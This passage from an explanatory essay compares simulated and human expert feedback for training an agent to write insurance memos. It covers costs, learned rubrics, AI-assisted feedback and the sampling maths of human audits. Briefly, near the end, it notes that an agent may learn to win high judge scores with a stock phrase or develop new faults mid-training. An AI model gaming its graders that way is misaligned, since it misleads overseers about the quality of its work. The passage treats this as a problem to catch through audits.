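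### Simulated and human experts side by side

| | Simulated expert | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a million episodes | About $20,000 on the assumptions above | About $25 million |
| Speed | Seconds per reply, with many conversations at once | Minutes per reply, plus waiting time |
| Repeatability | The developer can restore the same standard and random numbers | People remember earlier drafts and may score the same memo differently |
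| Rare cases | As many as the developer thinks to include | Few in a random sample, but people may recognise a fault nobody expected |
| Validity | Depends on tests against real experts | Direct evidence of experts' judgement, which haste or flattery can distort |
| Response to real change | None until someone updates the program | Possible as soon as the experts hear of the change |

### Dividing the work between experts and a simulation

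The two methods have different strengths, so a developer can combine them. For the warehouse memos, underwriters would write the criteria and review a sample throughout training, while the simulation would supply most of the practice. If the underwriters disagreed with the simulated scores too often, the developer would pause training and correct the simulation.

Experts needn't write every criterion from scratch. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) tests a method that learns reusable criteria from the comments experts leave in documents. One test is whether the criteria help predict comments on new work. The full method did better than all the baselines, including reusing the comment from the most similar earlier case, which averaged 1.58 out of 10 across nine kinds of document. An underwriter could then correct the draft criteria, and changes from one month to the next would be easier to see.

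Models can also help people give feedback. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which some teaching assistants could adopt or edit a model's suggestions when they commented on essays. Their students revised the essays better than students who got feedback from assistants working alone. One likely reason is that people overlook items on a long list of criteria. The trial didn't train an agent, and nobody's standard changed. I would be more cautious about using model suggestions in an audit, because an underwriter who sees the model's verdict first may simply agree with it.

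The underwriters should therefore score each sampled memo before they see the simulated score. How many memos they need to review depends on how common the faults are. If a share f of episodes contains a fault, the chance of finding at least one example in n randomly chosen episodes is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Underwriters who review 1 per cent of a million episodes complete 10,000 reviews, or 100 for every 10,000 episodes. If they recognise a fault whenever they see it, 100 reviews give them a 95 per cent chance of catching one that affects 3 per cent of episodes, but only about a 10 per cent chance of catching one that affects one episode in a thousand. They would need about 1,000 reviews on average to find the rarer fault, by which time the agent would have trained for 100,000 episodes.

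The developer could find some faults sooner by also sending underwriters the memos on which two judge models disagree. It would still need random samples, because both judges may give high scores to the same stock phrase. The reviews have to continue throughout training, as the Pong experiment showed, because an agent can develop a new fault after the first sample.

Disagreement can rise because the simulation has become less accurate or because the underwriters have changed their standard. In the second case, the insurer has to decide whether to adopt the new standard before the developer programs it. Having underwriters regrade old memos mixed in with new ones helps to tell the two cases apart. An underwriter who spends ten minutes on each of 20 old memos needs a little over three hours, which costs $500 at the same hourly rate. Ten underwriters could do this every month for $60,000 a year,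 about a quarter of the cost of reviewing 1 per cent of the episodes.
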